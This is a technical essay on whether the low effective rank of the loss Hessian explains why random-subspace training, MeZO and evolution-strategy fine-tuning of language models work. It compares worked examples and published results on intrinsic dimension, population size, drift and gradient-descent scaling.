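Suppose the optimum lies at distance R from the start in a space of D dimensions, and training can move only within a random d-dimensional subspace through the start. Rotating the subspace at random is equivalent to fixing it and rotating the direction to the optimum, so we can let the subspace be the first d coordinates, measured from the start. The squares of the optimum's D coordinates add up to R², and each averages R²/D. The first d squares therefore add up to R²d/D on average, which leaves an average squared distance of R²(1 − d/D) between the optimum and the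 closest point in the subspace.

### Effective rank 2, but 900,000 dimensions

If a loss's Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1 and a million eigenvalues of one millionth each, its trace and effective rank are both 2, so the MeZO bound gives a slowdown factor of only 4.

Now suppose training has reached the bottom of the sharp direction, so all the remaining loss is in the flat directions. These all have the same curvature, so the loss is proportional to the squared distance from the optimum. Keeping the sharp coordinate fixed uses one of the subspace's d dimensions, and the others remove (d − 1)/1,000,000 of the loss. Removing 90% of the loss therefore takes about 900,000 dimensions.

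Making the flat directions a thousand times flatter would lower the effective rank to 1.001, but the subspace would still need 900,000 dimensions. Ling and colleagues' inference therefore fails even when the effective rank is almost as low as it can be. The starting point is plausible, since gradient descent in a valley removes the loss in the sharp directions first.

### Effective rank a billion, but 100 dimensions

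In the opposite case, the loss has a curvature of 1 in each of a billion directions. Its effective rank is a billion, the worst case for zeroth-order training. The loss is half the squared distance to the optimum, so the parameter settings that meet a given target loss form a ball around the optimum.

Suppose the start is almost good enough, so that the ball's squared radius is 99.99999% of the squared distance from the start to the optimum. The subspace then has to capture only one ten-millionth of that squared distance, which 100 dimensions out of a billion do on average. The share varies from one random subspace to the next, but about 130 dimensions would succeed almost every time. Removing 90% of the loss, however, would take 900 million dimensions.

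The inference in the MeZO paper fails here because there was almost nothing left to learn. The untrained Qwen model whose d90 on GSM8K was zero is similar.

### The general rule for hitting a target

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, worked out how the number of dimensions needed for training depends on the starting point and the target loss ε. Their threshold training dimension is the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional subspace through the starting point almost always contains a point with a loss of ε or less.

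Seen from the start, the points that meet the target cover part of the surrounding sphere of directions. That part grows if the target is looser or the start is closer, just as the moon would fill more of the sky if it were nearer. Larsen and colleagues measure its size by its Gaussian width w, which is how far it extends, on average, along a vector of independent standard normal numbers. For the directions within an s-dimensional subspace, w² is about s, so w² acts as a dimension. The threshold is then

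d* = D − w²

Smaller subspaces almost always miss the target. If the covered part of the sphere is convex, the theorem guarantees that larger ones hit the target with high probability. Otherwise, it guarantees this only for the convex hull of the covered part, which also includes any gaps.

For a quadratic loss, the points that meet the target form an ellipsoid. Its radius along eigenvector i is rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ), where λᵢ is the eigenvalue, so sharp directions are narrow and flat ones are wide. If R is the distance from the start to the optimum, the threshold is at most about

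Σ R²/(R² + rᵢ²) = Σ λᵢR²/(λᵢR² + 2ε)

Each direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if the ellipsoid is much narrower than R along it, and nearly 0 if the ellipsoid is much wider. The sum therefore roughly counts the directions with curvature above 2ε/R². This cut-off depends on the start and the target, neither of which affects the effective rank.

The formula gives about 909,000 for the loss with a million flat directions, close to the true value of 900,000. It gives 500 million for the loss with equal curvature everywhere, where the true value is 100. Larsen and colleagues note that the bound becomes looser as the starting point approaches the target.

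The distance doesn't affect the threshold if the flat directions are exactly flat and the target is the minimum itself, because the threshold is then the exact rank. Araya and colleagues also prove that stretching the parameter space doesn't change their strict version of intrinsic dimension. For example, a Hessian with one eigenvalue of 1, 99 of 0.01 and the rest zero has an effective rank of 1.99. Stretching the space can make all 100 non-zero eigenvalues equal, which raises the effective rank to 100, but the strict intrinsic dimension is 100 both before and after.

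### What a small subspace does imply

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, derive a more precise formula for quadratic losses. For a subspace of dimension d, they find the number κ for which

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = d

On average, training in the subspace then removes a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the loss along eigenvector i. This share is close to 1 when λᵢ is far above κ and close to 0 when λᵢ is far below it. In 30 synthetic tests, the formula predicted the required dimension with a median error of 0.45% and a maximum of 5.4%.

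The formula also leads to a limit on the effective rank. The share removed is largest along the sharpest direction, where it is λ/(λ + κ), with λ the largest eigenvalue. The share of the total loss removed can't exceed this, wherever the start is. Replacing λᵢ + κ with λ + κ in the sum can only lower it, so d is at least the trace divided by λ + κ. Since the trace is r times λ, where r is the effective rank, d is at least r times the largest share. Therefore

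effective rank ≤ d / (share of the loss removed)

If training in 300 random dimensions removes half of the loss above its minimum, the effective rank is at most 600. Such a result supports the MeZO assumption. The loss with equal curvature is consistent with this limit, because 100 random dimensions remove only one ten-millionth of the loss above its minimum, which allows an effective rank of up to a billion.

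There is no similar limit in the other direction. Cheng and colleagues measured how many dimensions were needed for half of the random subspaces to remove 90% of the loss, with the start equally far from the optimum along every eigenvector. The effective ranks below follow from the spectra they used:

| Eigenvalues | Parameters | Effective rank | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 equal, the rest zero | 4,096 | 128 | 115 |
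| Falling exponentially, as e^(−i/50) | 4,096 | 50 | 181 |
| Falling as 1/i² | 4,096 | 1.6 | 14 |
| Falling as 1/i | 1,024 | 7.5 | 686 |

The spectrum that falls as 1/i has a low effective rank, yet a random subspace needs two thirds of all the dimensions.

The threshold depends on the direction from the start to the optimum, as well as on the distance between those points and the spectrum. When Cheng and colleagues changed only this direction, the threshold changed by a factor of up to 37. Using the measured curvature of a trained network with 109,386 parameters, they predicted a threshold of 7 dimensions when they ignored the direction and 152 when they included it. The measured threshold was 151.

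### Why the limit does not carry over to language models

RoBERTa-Large needed 322 dimensions for MRPC. If training in those dimensions removed half of the removable training loss, and if the loss were quadratic, the effective rank would be at most about 640. The model was not already close to fully trained on MRPC at the start, because Aghajanyan and colleagues gave it a randomly initialised output layer. But they report accuracy, which can rise a long way while much of the loss remains. Reporting the training loss at each d would show how much of it was removed.

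The other condition is harder to meet, because the loss of a real network is not quadratic. For example, the loss ¼(‖θ‖² − 1)² is zero everywhere on the sphere of radius 1. Every line through a starting point inside the sphere crosses it, so training in one random dimension is enough to reduce the loss to zero. At each point on the sphere, the Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 2, in the direction pointing out from the centre. Every direction points outward at some point on the sphere, so a matrix that bounds the Hessian over the whole sphere needs a curvature of at least 2 in every direction. If the region in the MeZO assumption includes the sphere, the effective rank of the bounding matrix is D, although the intrinsic dimension is 1.

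Tests of how well a quadratic model describes real networks give mixed results. Larsen and colleagues replaced a two-layer convolutional network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. On two simple image data sets, the threshold stayed about the same. Cheng and colleagues compared quadratic models with actual training in random subspaces:

| Network | Parameters | Quadratic model | Actual training |
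|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected | 6,634 | 1,478 | 939 to 1,195 |
| Small convolutional | 19,466 | 431 | 3,072 to 6,144 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 437 (predicted) | About 6,000 |

The two columns use different definitions of success, so some disagreement is expected, but for the convolutional networks they differ by a factor of 7 to 14. The number of dimensions needed also depends on the optimiser. The small convolutional network needed 1.6 to 2 times as many with SGD as with AdamW, although the loss function was the same.

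### Changing the starting point

Larsen and colleagues tested how the starting point affects the threshold in three image networks with between 20,500 and 272,500 parameters. They trained each network normally for a few steps, then restricted further training to a random subspace. For high target accuracies, the threshold fell more after 8 steps of normal training than after 4, and more still after 16, except in a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST, where the initial training made no difference. These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of distance, because curvature can also change quickly in the first steps of training.

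Larsen and colleagues also built subspaces from the main directions of an earlier full training run. With these, 20 to 60 dimensions were enough to match the accuracy of full training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose sharply at about ten dimensions, which is the number of classes. They suggest that the first ten are the sharp directions, along which the parameters bounce back and forth and training makes very little progress.

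Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, varied the distance of the initial parameters from zero. Accuracy in random subspaces fell when this distance was larger than in standard initialisation, so the intrinsic dimension of a given network and task can depend on the initialisation. Training worked best where the trace of the Hessian was large compared with the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The square of that ratio is the participation ratio, a measure of effective rank. Training therefore worked better where effective rank was higher by this measure, the opposite of what one would expect if low effective rank made subspace training easy.

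This is only weak evidence against the MeZO assumption. The participation ratio was about 40 at standard initialisation, still tiny compared with the number of parameters. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) also links high values of Fort and Scherlis's ratio to networks that make unconfident predictions and have a low initial loss. This better starting point may be enough to explain the success, regardless of the curvature.

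### What the small dimensions do support

A low d90 shows that good solutions are plentiful near a pretrained model, and it also removes one obstacle to zeroth-order training. Each MeZO step moves the model along a single random vector, so after 20,000 steps the tuned model lies in a random subspace of 20,000 dimensions. MeZO therefore can't reliably reach a target in fewer steps than the threshold dimension for that target.

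MeZO nearly matches backpropagation on SST-2 and SQuAD, which implies that, for those tasks, a random subspace with 0.00015% of the 13-billion-parameter model's dimensions contains a good solution. The intrinsic dimension is therefore low. MeZO needs a low intrinsic dimension to succeed, whatever explains its success, so a low intrinsic dimension alone cannot show that the explanation is low effective rank.

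### Pre-training without flattening

The fall in d90 during pre-training doesn't show that pre-training lowers the effective rank, because d90 could fall even if the spectrum stayed fixed. Suppose the loss curves equally in 10,000 directions and is exactly flat in all others, so the effective rank is always 10,000. If the start is ten times as far from the optimum as the target allows, measured along the curved directions only, a random subspace needs 9,900 dimensions to reach the target. At twice the allowed distance it needs 7,500, at 1.1 times about 1,700, and at 1.01 times about 200.

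Pre-training could also change which directions contain the remaining loss. In the example with a million flat directions, a subspace needs 900,000 dimensions to remove 90% of the loss if all of it lies in those directions. With the same Hessian and the same amount of loss, about ten dimensions are enough if the loss lies in the one sharp direction. This explanation fits the RoBERTa experiments better than a start close to the target, because the models' random output layers left plenty of loss to remove.

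To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the direction and distance to a fine-tuned solution, and the training loss reached in random subspaces of increasing size. They would need to take these measurements on the same language model at a series of pre-training checkpoints, using the fine-tuning loss and a fixed prompt. If the threshold for a fixed loss fell while the effective rank stayed the same, the starting point would be the better explanation. If both fell, researchers could use Cheng and colleagues' formula to work out how much of the drop came from the spectrum, by putting the later checkpoint's curvature and the earlier one's distance and direction into it. An effective rank well above d divided by the share of loss removed would mean that the quadratic model had failed.

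Cheng and colleagues combined curvature and subspace measurements only for small image networks. They also fine-tuned bert-tiny, a pretrained language model, on SST-2 with its word embeddings frozen. Fine-tuning needed 1,792 to 2,560 dimensions, or about 0.5% of the 413,314 trainable parameters, compared with 14% to 32% for the image networks, which were trained from scratch. The models and tasks differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of pre-training, but bert-tiny is small enough to make both kinds of measurement practical.

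## Does effective rank explain why models can be fine-tuned without backpropagation?

Low effective rank is at best part of the explanation. Fine-tuning without backpropagation seems to work because random movement reduces reward much less than movement along the gradient increases it. Whether this holds depends on the Hessian's trace relative to the gradient. Effective rank instead affects how much more slowly such a method improves than gradient descent, but none of the experiments below measured that difference.

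### Thirty copies per step

Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies (ES) mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared ES, with 30 copies per step, against PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation. All three processed the same number of training questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

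| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per question | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The researchers used the same ES settings for every model but searched for good PPO and GRPO settings for each one. In a second task, they rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for short answers. ES and GRPO earned similar rewards (0.919 and 0.911), but ES changed the model's output probabilities about half as much. When the penalty on such changes was weak or absent, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with ES never did.

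The large lead on Countdown may not be typical. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on four tasks, and ES scored between 1.5 and 5.2 points higher than GRPO. Neither comparison measures the slowdown factor in the MeZO bound, because reinforcement learning also uses a noisy gradient, estimated from sampled answers. ES can match reinforcement learning and still be far slower than exact gradient ascent.

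Qiu and colleagues suggested that low intrinsic dimension might explain why 30 copies of the model are enough, but it doesn't by itself explain how evolution strategies (ES) work despite their own noise.

### Signal, noise and curvature

At each step, ES draws N random vectors εᵢ, each with one standard normal entry per parameter, and scores the models θ + σεᵢ. It converts each reward into a z-score Zᵢ, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the population's average. It then adds

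(α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)

to the parameters, where α is the step size. This moves the model towards copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

Dailey and colleagues analyse this update by splitting each εᵢ into a component uᵢ along the gradient and a remainder perpendicular to it. If the reward changes linearly with the parameters, a copy's z-score is uᵢ. The movement along the gradient is then α times the average of uᵢ², which has an expected value of α for any N. The perpendicular parts each have a length of about √d, where d is the number of parameters, and point in unrelated directions, so averaging N of them gives a perpendicular movement of about α√(d/N). With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, √(d/N) is about 15,000, the ratio of irrelevant to useful movement quoted earlier.

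On an even slope the irrelevant movement costs nothing. With curvature, the expected gain in reward per step is approximately

αρ‖g‖ − α² tr(Q) / 2N

Here g is the gradient of the reward, and Q is the Hessian of the reward with its sign reversed, so that a positive eigenvalue means the reward bends downwards. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a copy's reward and its component along the gradient. The step gains on average only if the population is larger than

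N = α tr(Q) / (2ρ‖g‖)

The number of parameters, d, doesn't appear in the expression for this break-even population, but it can affect it through the other quantities. The trace is a sum over d eigenvalues, so if the average eigenvalue stayed the same as models grew, the trace would grow in proportion to d. The break-even population would too, unless the gradient also grew. The factor ρ depends on the trace of Q², which can grow in the same way.

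The break-even population is also proportional to the step size, so halving the step size halves the population needed. Dailey and colleagues used α = 0.0005 and N = 30, so steady progress implies that tr(Q) was below 120,000 × ρ‖g‖. Whether a population of 30 is enough therefore depends on the step size as well as the reward surface.

### Why a small trace is not a low effective rank

Two billion-parameter surfaces can have the same trace and opposite effective ranks. Suppose one has 1,000 eigenvalues of 100 and is flat in all other directions, while the other has a curvature of 0.0001 in every direction. Both traces are 100,000. If the gradient has length 1, the rewards are exact, σ is 0.001 and α is 0.0005, the formulas give:

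| | 1,000 sharp directions | Equal curvature everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Correlation ρ | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Break-even population | 61 | 25 |
| Longest useful step of gradient ascent, relative to ES with N = 30 | 82 times | 33 million times |

ES needs fewer copies on the surface with the highest possible effective rank. With the trace fixed, concentrating the curvature in fewer directions makes it vary more from one perturbation to the next, which hides the differences due to slope. On that surface, though, gradient ascent could move 33 million times as far per step as ES. Low effective rank would explain why ES isn't hopelessly slow compared with gradient ascent, but it isn't needed to explain why ES makes progress at all.

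The two-term formula also ignores overshooting along the gradient. If the gradient points in the sharpest direction and ρ is close to 1, the overshooting penalty exceeds the noise penalty when N is larger than the effective rank. With an effective rank of 5, one of the two values calculated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, noise might not be the main limit on a population of 30.

### Every copy worse, the model better

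While tuning Qwen2.5 7B on Sudoku and Countdown, Dailey and colleagues found long stretches in which all 30 copies scored below the current model, yet the model kept improving. They saw the same thing in another 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, and in a 60,000-parameter image network trained from scratch with 16 copies.

Their formulas explain how this is possible. Curvature raises the loss of a copy by ½σ² tr(Q) on average, but it raises the loss of the updated model by only ½(α²/N) tr(Q). When α is half of σ and N = 30, the increase for a copy is 120 times the increase for the updated model. The increase is nearly the same for every copy, because random vectors in billions of dimensions have almost identical lengths. Converting the losses to z-scores therefore removes the shared increase and preserves the ranking.

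The researchers then perturbed saved checkpoints in 300 random directions, at sizes from σ = 0.0001 to 0.002. Before training, the average reward hardly changed with the size of the perturbation. By step 100, larger perturbations clearly lowered it, and by step 500 the perturbed Sudoku models at σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the current model. On a quadratic surface the average fall is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so the trace must have been close to zero at the start and then risen. It may have started near zero because positive and negative curvatures cancelled.

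The size of this gap depends on the number of curved directions. In the model, the gap in standard deviations equals √(pφ/2), where p is the participation ratio (which Dailey and colleagues call effective rank) and φ is the share of the variation in reward that is due to curvature. Since φ can't exceed 1, a gap of three standard deviations requires a participation ratio of at least 18. If φ were a quarter, the participation ratio would be 72. The researchers point out that p could be calculated directly from the gap if φ were estimated, but they don't report an estimate. Without one, the gap only sets a minimum for p, so it can't support the argument for low effective rank, which needs a maximum.

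With smaller perturbations, more of the perturbed copies beat the current model, but training was slower. Even when the model answers deterministically, its score on a fixed set of 800 problems jumps as the parameters change, and at σ = 0.0001 these jumps hide most of the slope. The slope is easier to detect at larger perturbation sizes, until variation in curvature hides it again. Directions that ranked well at one size mostly ranked well at others too.

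ES also did better than a simpler rule that took a step of the same length towards the best of the 30 copies, as the model predicts. The best of 30 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. With the step lengths matched, the simpler rule therefore moves 37% (2.04/√30) as far along the gradient as ES, with the same amount of noise.

Dailey and colleagues tested the noise penalty most directly by computing 30 independent updates from Sudoku checkpoints at each of several population sizes, N. The average improvement rose with N and levelled off at around N = 30, while the length of the update kept shrinking in proportion to 1/√N. Both results match the formula. But they used one size of language model and a fixed step size, so the test doesn't show that the plateau stays at N = 30 in larger models.

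It also does not show that 30 is the best choice. If α is retuned for each population size, the largest expected gain per step is Nρ²‖g‖²/(2 tr(Q)). This is proportional to N, so the gain per copy evaluated is the same for any population size, as in the MeZO bound when the effective rank is large. A population of 30 is mainly useful on hardware that can score many copies at once.

### How often a random change helps

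In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) attribute the success of small populations to a few sharply curved directions whose number doesn't grow with the model. They perturbed Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters 240 times and calculated the expected improvement on GSM8K and two multiple-choice tests from the best of N perturbations. With small perturbations, the improvement levelled off when N reached about 30 to 40 for every model. They take this as evidence against the worst-case dependence on dimension.

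But almost any surface with a slope would give this result. On an even slope, half of all random perturbations raise the reward, however many parameters the model has. The expected best of N draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for N = 10, 2.04 for 30 and 2.25 for 50, so the best reward rises more slowly as N grows, regardless of dimension. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this flattening is generic. Their test does show that curvature doesn't outweigh the slope at that perturbation size, which again limits how large the Hessian's trace can be relative to the gradient.

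They also estimated the curvature of the reward itself and report that its participation ratio and effective rank fall as models grow. Both measures are at least 1 by definition, but the plotted values are around one hundred-millionth, so they appear to be fractions of the parameter count. If so, a fraction that halved between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models would mean that the measure itself had grown sevenfold. The plot therefore doesn't establish that larger models have fewer curved directions.

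Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They perturbed Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the share of perturbations that improve performance on a task rises with model size. They call the region around a large pretrained model a thicket of specialists, because a perturbation that helps with one task often harms others.

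Liang and colleagues' figures don't show the same trend. At σ = 0.001, the perturbation size Gan and Isola used, 0% of perturbations improved the GSM8K score of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 44% at 1.5 billion, 29% at 3 billion and 11% at 7 billion. The 7-billion model already scored 94% before any change, so it had little room to improve, which may explain some of the disagreement.

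Gan and Isola exploited the thicket without step-by-step training. Their method, RandOpt, tries thousands of random changes to the pretrained model's weights, keeps the best 50 resulting models, and takes a vote among their answers to each question. On Countdown, 2,000 tries brought the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 70% in 3.2 minutes on 200 GPUs. PPO, GRPO and ES reached about 79% with 50 votes each. On GSM8K, RandOpt raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 points came from putting answers the model already had into the required format, and 12.3 from correcting wrong answers.

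In Dailey and colleagues' runs, such lucky guesses ran out. If Qiu and colleagues' runs are similar, they can't depend on lucky guesses throughout. The two findings are consistent if the thicket describes the start of fine-tuning, when the slope is large and the average curvature is small. Later, curvature makes nearly every guess worse than the current model, and only the averaged update still improves the model.

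The kind of reward also limits how small a population can be. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward often gives perturbed models identical scores, and such perturbations provide no information. If only 10% of perturbations were informative, a population of 30 would contain no informative ones about 4% of the time, and a population of 5 about 59% of the time. With a reward that varies continuously, such as the probability of the correct answer, a single perturbation is enough. This explanation doesn't depend on curvature or the number of parameters, so a minimum workable population isn't necessarily evidence about either.

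### Drift and forgetting

Most of each ES step is in directions that barely change the loss, and this movement accumulates. On a flat loss surface, the squared distance from the starting point after T steps should be α²Td/N, as in a random walk. For Hoy and colleagues' model, with d = 4 billion parameters, α = 0.00075 and N = 30, this gives a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. The corresponding distances for GRPO were 1.0 and 1.8, in a direction almost perpendicular to that of ES.

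This agreement is less informative about curvature than it looks. Z-scores make each step almost the same length regardless of the reward, so the steps add up like a random walk unless there is a strong pull back towards the optimum. If the copies' rewards had a standard deviation of 0.02, even a curvature of 1 in every direction would reduce the squared distance by only about 2% over 400 steps, although the trace would then be 4 billion and the noise penalty would make training impossible.

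The model's performance after drifting is better evidence that most directions are nearly flat. Accuracy stayed close to or above the expected level all along the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions. After the first task, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen only from 77.5% to 77.0%. If random drift caused the whole drop and the surface were quadratic, the trace of the Hessian for MMLU accuracy would be about 5,000, or roughly one millionth per parameter. Calculating the effective rank from this trace would also require the largest eigenvalue, which Hoy and colleagues didn't measure.

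The damage grew as training continued. MMLU fell to 73.8% after four tasks of 100 steps each, while GRPO's score rose slightly. With a constant trace, the expected drop at that stage would be 2 points, but the actual drop was 3.7. When each task got 300 steps, ES reached higher accuracy on single tasks, but the model lost much of what it had learned on earlier ones. Directions that are flat for the task in training may be curved for other tasks, so a low effective rank on the training reward doesn't protect the model's other abilities.

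Noise can eventually hurt the training task too. Researchers working on a method called Hyper-ES have also made this argument. Liang and colleagues found that with fixed settings the reward often rises and then declines, under both ES and GRPO. They explain this with a quadratic surface that has a few sharp directions and many slightly curved ones. Training quickly improves the reward along the sharp directions, while noise slowly builds up in the others. They add that the model may drift into a different region of the surface, which a quadratic can't describe.

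Their formulas imply that noise in a curved direction builds up until the pull of the curvature balances it. Flatter directions take longer to reach this balance, but each eventually lowers the reward by the same amount as a sharp one. In the earlier example with ten eigenvalues of 1 and a billion of one millionth, the flat directions together would eventually lower the reward 100 million times as much as the sharp ones. The long-run penalty therefore depends on the exact rank, and low effective rank only delays it. Fine-tuning for a few hundred steps can finish long before the full penalty builds up. Larger populations, smaller steps late in training, or stopping when the reward peaks also help.

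### Outputs instead of parameters

In the kernel account of Zhe Li and colleagues, the error in a step's effect on the outputs depends on the number of perturbations and outputs, but not on the number of parameters. This account can be applied to a population of 30. If a and b are the gradients of two outputs, scaled to length 1, ordinary training on one output changes the other in proportion to a·b. A zeroth-order estimate of a·b from N normally distributed perturbations has a standard error of √((1 + (a·b)²)/N).

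With 30 perturbations, the error is between 0.18 and 0.26. That is tolerable for closely related outputs, where a·b is near 1, but larger than the true value when a·b is 0.1. This pattern matches their results for similar and dissimilar digits. According to their analysis, it makes little difference whether the random entries are normally distributed or are all +1 or −1.

This account leaves out curvature, so it covers only the slope term in Dailey and colleagues' formula and would hold even if the effective rank were a billion. The two accounts are therefore compatible.

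### Training from scratch

Small populations don't seem to work for pre-training, which suggests that their success in fine-tuning doesn't come from some general property of large networks. Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found that pre-training needs large populations, which EGGROLL, their form of ES, makes practical by using low-rank perturbations. RandOpt's accuracy was near zero on models without pre-training, at every size tested. In a toy version that predicts the next value of a curve, small perturbations of an untrained network hardly changed its predictions, while small perturbations of a network trained on many kinds of curve produced many plausible continuations.

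But training from scratch doesn't always require a large population, since the 60,000-parameter image network learned with 16 copies. The noise-and-curvature formula is consistent with both outcomes. Pre-training could need more copies because the trace is larger relative to the gradient, because rewards are less informative, or because noise has more time to build up over a long run. Low effective rank could be a product of pre-training, as Malladi and colleagues assumed for MeZO, but none of these studies compared the trace and largest eigenvalue before and after pre-training.

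### What low effective rank predicts

Most of these observations are consistent with low effective rank but are not evidence for it. Progress with 30 copies, the plateau in population size and the fact that sideways movement is harmless all follow from a Hessian trace that is small relative to the gradient. The random-walk drift follows almost entirely from the update rule, and the flattening of best-of-N curves from the statistics of maxima.

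Low effective rank, unlike a small trace, predicts a limit on how many steps ES needs relative to exact gradient ascent. On the same reward, with the best step size for each method, ES should need at most about (r + N)/N times the number of steps in exact gradient ascent's worst-case guarantee, where r is the effective rank. With r = 300 and N = 30, this factor is 11. If r stays constant as models grow, the factor should too.

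Testing this would require a reward with a computable gradient, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. Researchers could start both methods from the same checkpoint, find the longest step at which each still improves the reward on average, and repeat this for models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. If the ratio between the two step lengths stayed near 10, that would strongly support the effective-rank account. If the ratio rose in proportion to model size while ES kept making progress with 30 copies, a small trace would be the better explanation.

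## Does effective rank govern training with backpropagation?

Effective rank mostly does not govern training with backpropagation. Zeroth-order methods depend on the Hessian's trace because every step includes random movement in all the parameters. Backpropagation gives the gradient without that movement, so the trace does not appear in the theory. The trace matters again when something else adds noise evenly across the parameters, as differentially private training does deliberately.

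### Exact gradient descent

On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum along eigenvector i by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ the eigenvalue. No direction affects any other, so adding a billion flat directions would not slow progress along the existing ones. The directions share only the learning rate, and the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) limits that rate, even at the edge of stability.

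Suppose a loss has curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, and each direction contributes 1 to the loss at the start. With a learning rate of 0.01, the loss in each direction falls as follows:

| Steps | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Gradient descent needs about 17,500 steps to remove 99% of this loss, although the effective rank is only 1.01. If all three curvatures were 100, the effective rank would be 3, the maximum, and one step would be enough. Concentrating the curvature slows training here because the sharpest direction limits the learning rate and the other directions are much flatter. The MeZO bound implies that a zeroth-order method would take about three times as many steps as gradient descent on the first loss and five times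 as many on the second, but both methods would still need far fewer steps on the second.

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) quotes the standard bound for convex losses, which limits the remaining loss after t steps to at most λR²/t, where λ is the sharpness and R is the distance to the solution. Neither the trace nor the number of parameters appears in this bound. The trace replaces λ in the corresponding zeroth-order bound of Yue and colleagues, so the effective rank describes the two methods' relative speed but does not determine how fast either one is.

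### How a power-law spectrum gives a power-law loss curve

With many eigenvalues instead of three, the separate stages in the table merge into a smooth curve. Kunstner and Bach work out this curve for a simple language model that predicts the next word from the current word alone, with one weight for each pair of words and a squared-error loss. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the frequencies of the words. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, which is Zipf's law. Kunstner and Bach study the more general case 1/k^α.

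Each current word's share of the initial loss is proportional to its frequency. If the learning rate is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, then after t steps gradient descent has learned what follows the t^(1/α) or so most common words and has barely started on the rest. For α above 1, adding up the shares of the remaining words gives

remaining loss ∝ t^(−(α − 1)/α)

With α = 2, for example, the loss falls as 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The loss along each direction decays exponentially, and the power law comes from adding up many decays with very different rates.

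The Hessian of this model consists of identical blocks, one for each possible next word. For a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the effective rank of a block and the approximate number of steps follow from the formulas:

| α | Effective rank of a block | Steps to remove 90% of the loss | Steps to remove 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all words equally common) | 32,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 360 | 110 | 270 |
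| 1 (Zipf's law) | 11 | 3,700 | 23,000 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 15 | 1,500 |

Training is fastest at the highest effective rank and slowest at an effective rank of 11. Training speed depends on how much of the loss lies in directions much flatter than the sharpest, which the effective rank doesn't measure. At α = 1, the rare words together account for most of the loss, and the number of steps needed grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. Kunstner and Bach found that real web text with a 32,000-token vocabulary followed this prediction closely.

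They also analysed sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient. Under Zipf's law, the number of steps it needs grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size, because a learning rate that suits common words no longer slows learning on rare ones. At α = 2, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent, so its advantage depends on the data.

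### The noise in SGD

Training on small batches adds noise of a different kind from MeZO's. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, write the expected change in loss from one step of SGD as

−η‖g‖² + ½η²(gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B)

where g is the gradient on all the data, B is the batch size and Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. The last term is the cost of noise. It multiplies the variance of the noise along each eigenvector by the curvature there and adds up the results, so the same amount of noise can be almost harmless or very damaging. In the earlier example with ten eigenvalues of 1 and a billion of one millionth, noise with a total variance of 1 gives:

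| Distribution of the noise | tr(HΣ) |
|---|---|
| Equal in every direction | 0.000001 |
| In proportion to the curvature | 0.01 |
| Only in the ten sharp directions | 1 |

Xinyan Li and colleagues found that the noise in real networks lies mostly in the sharp directions, so SGD is closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the ten outliers account for 99.99% of the penalty, although they make up only 1% of the trace. The bulk then adds almost nothing to the penalty, even though it raises the effective rank from 10 to 1,010.

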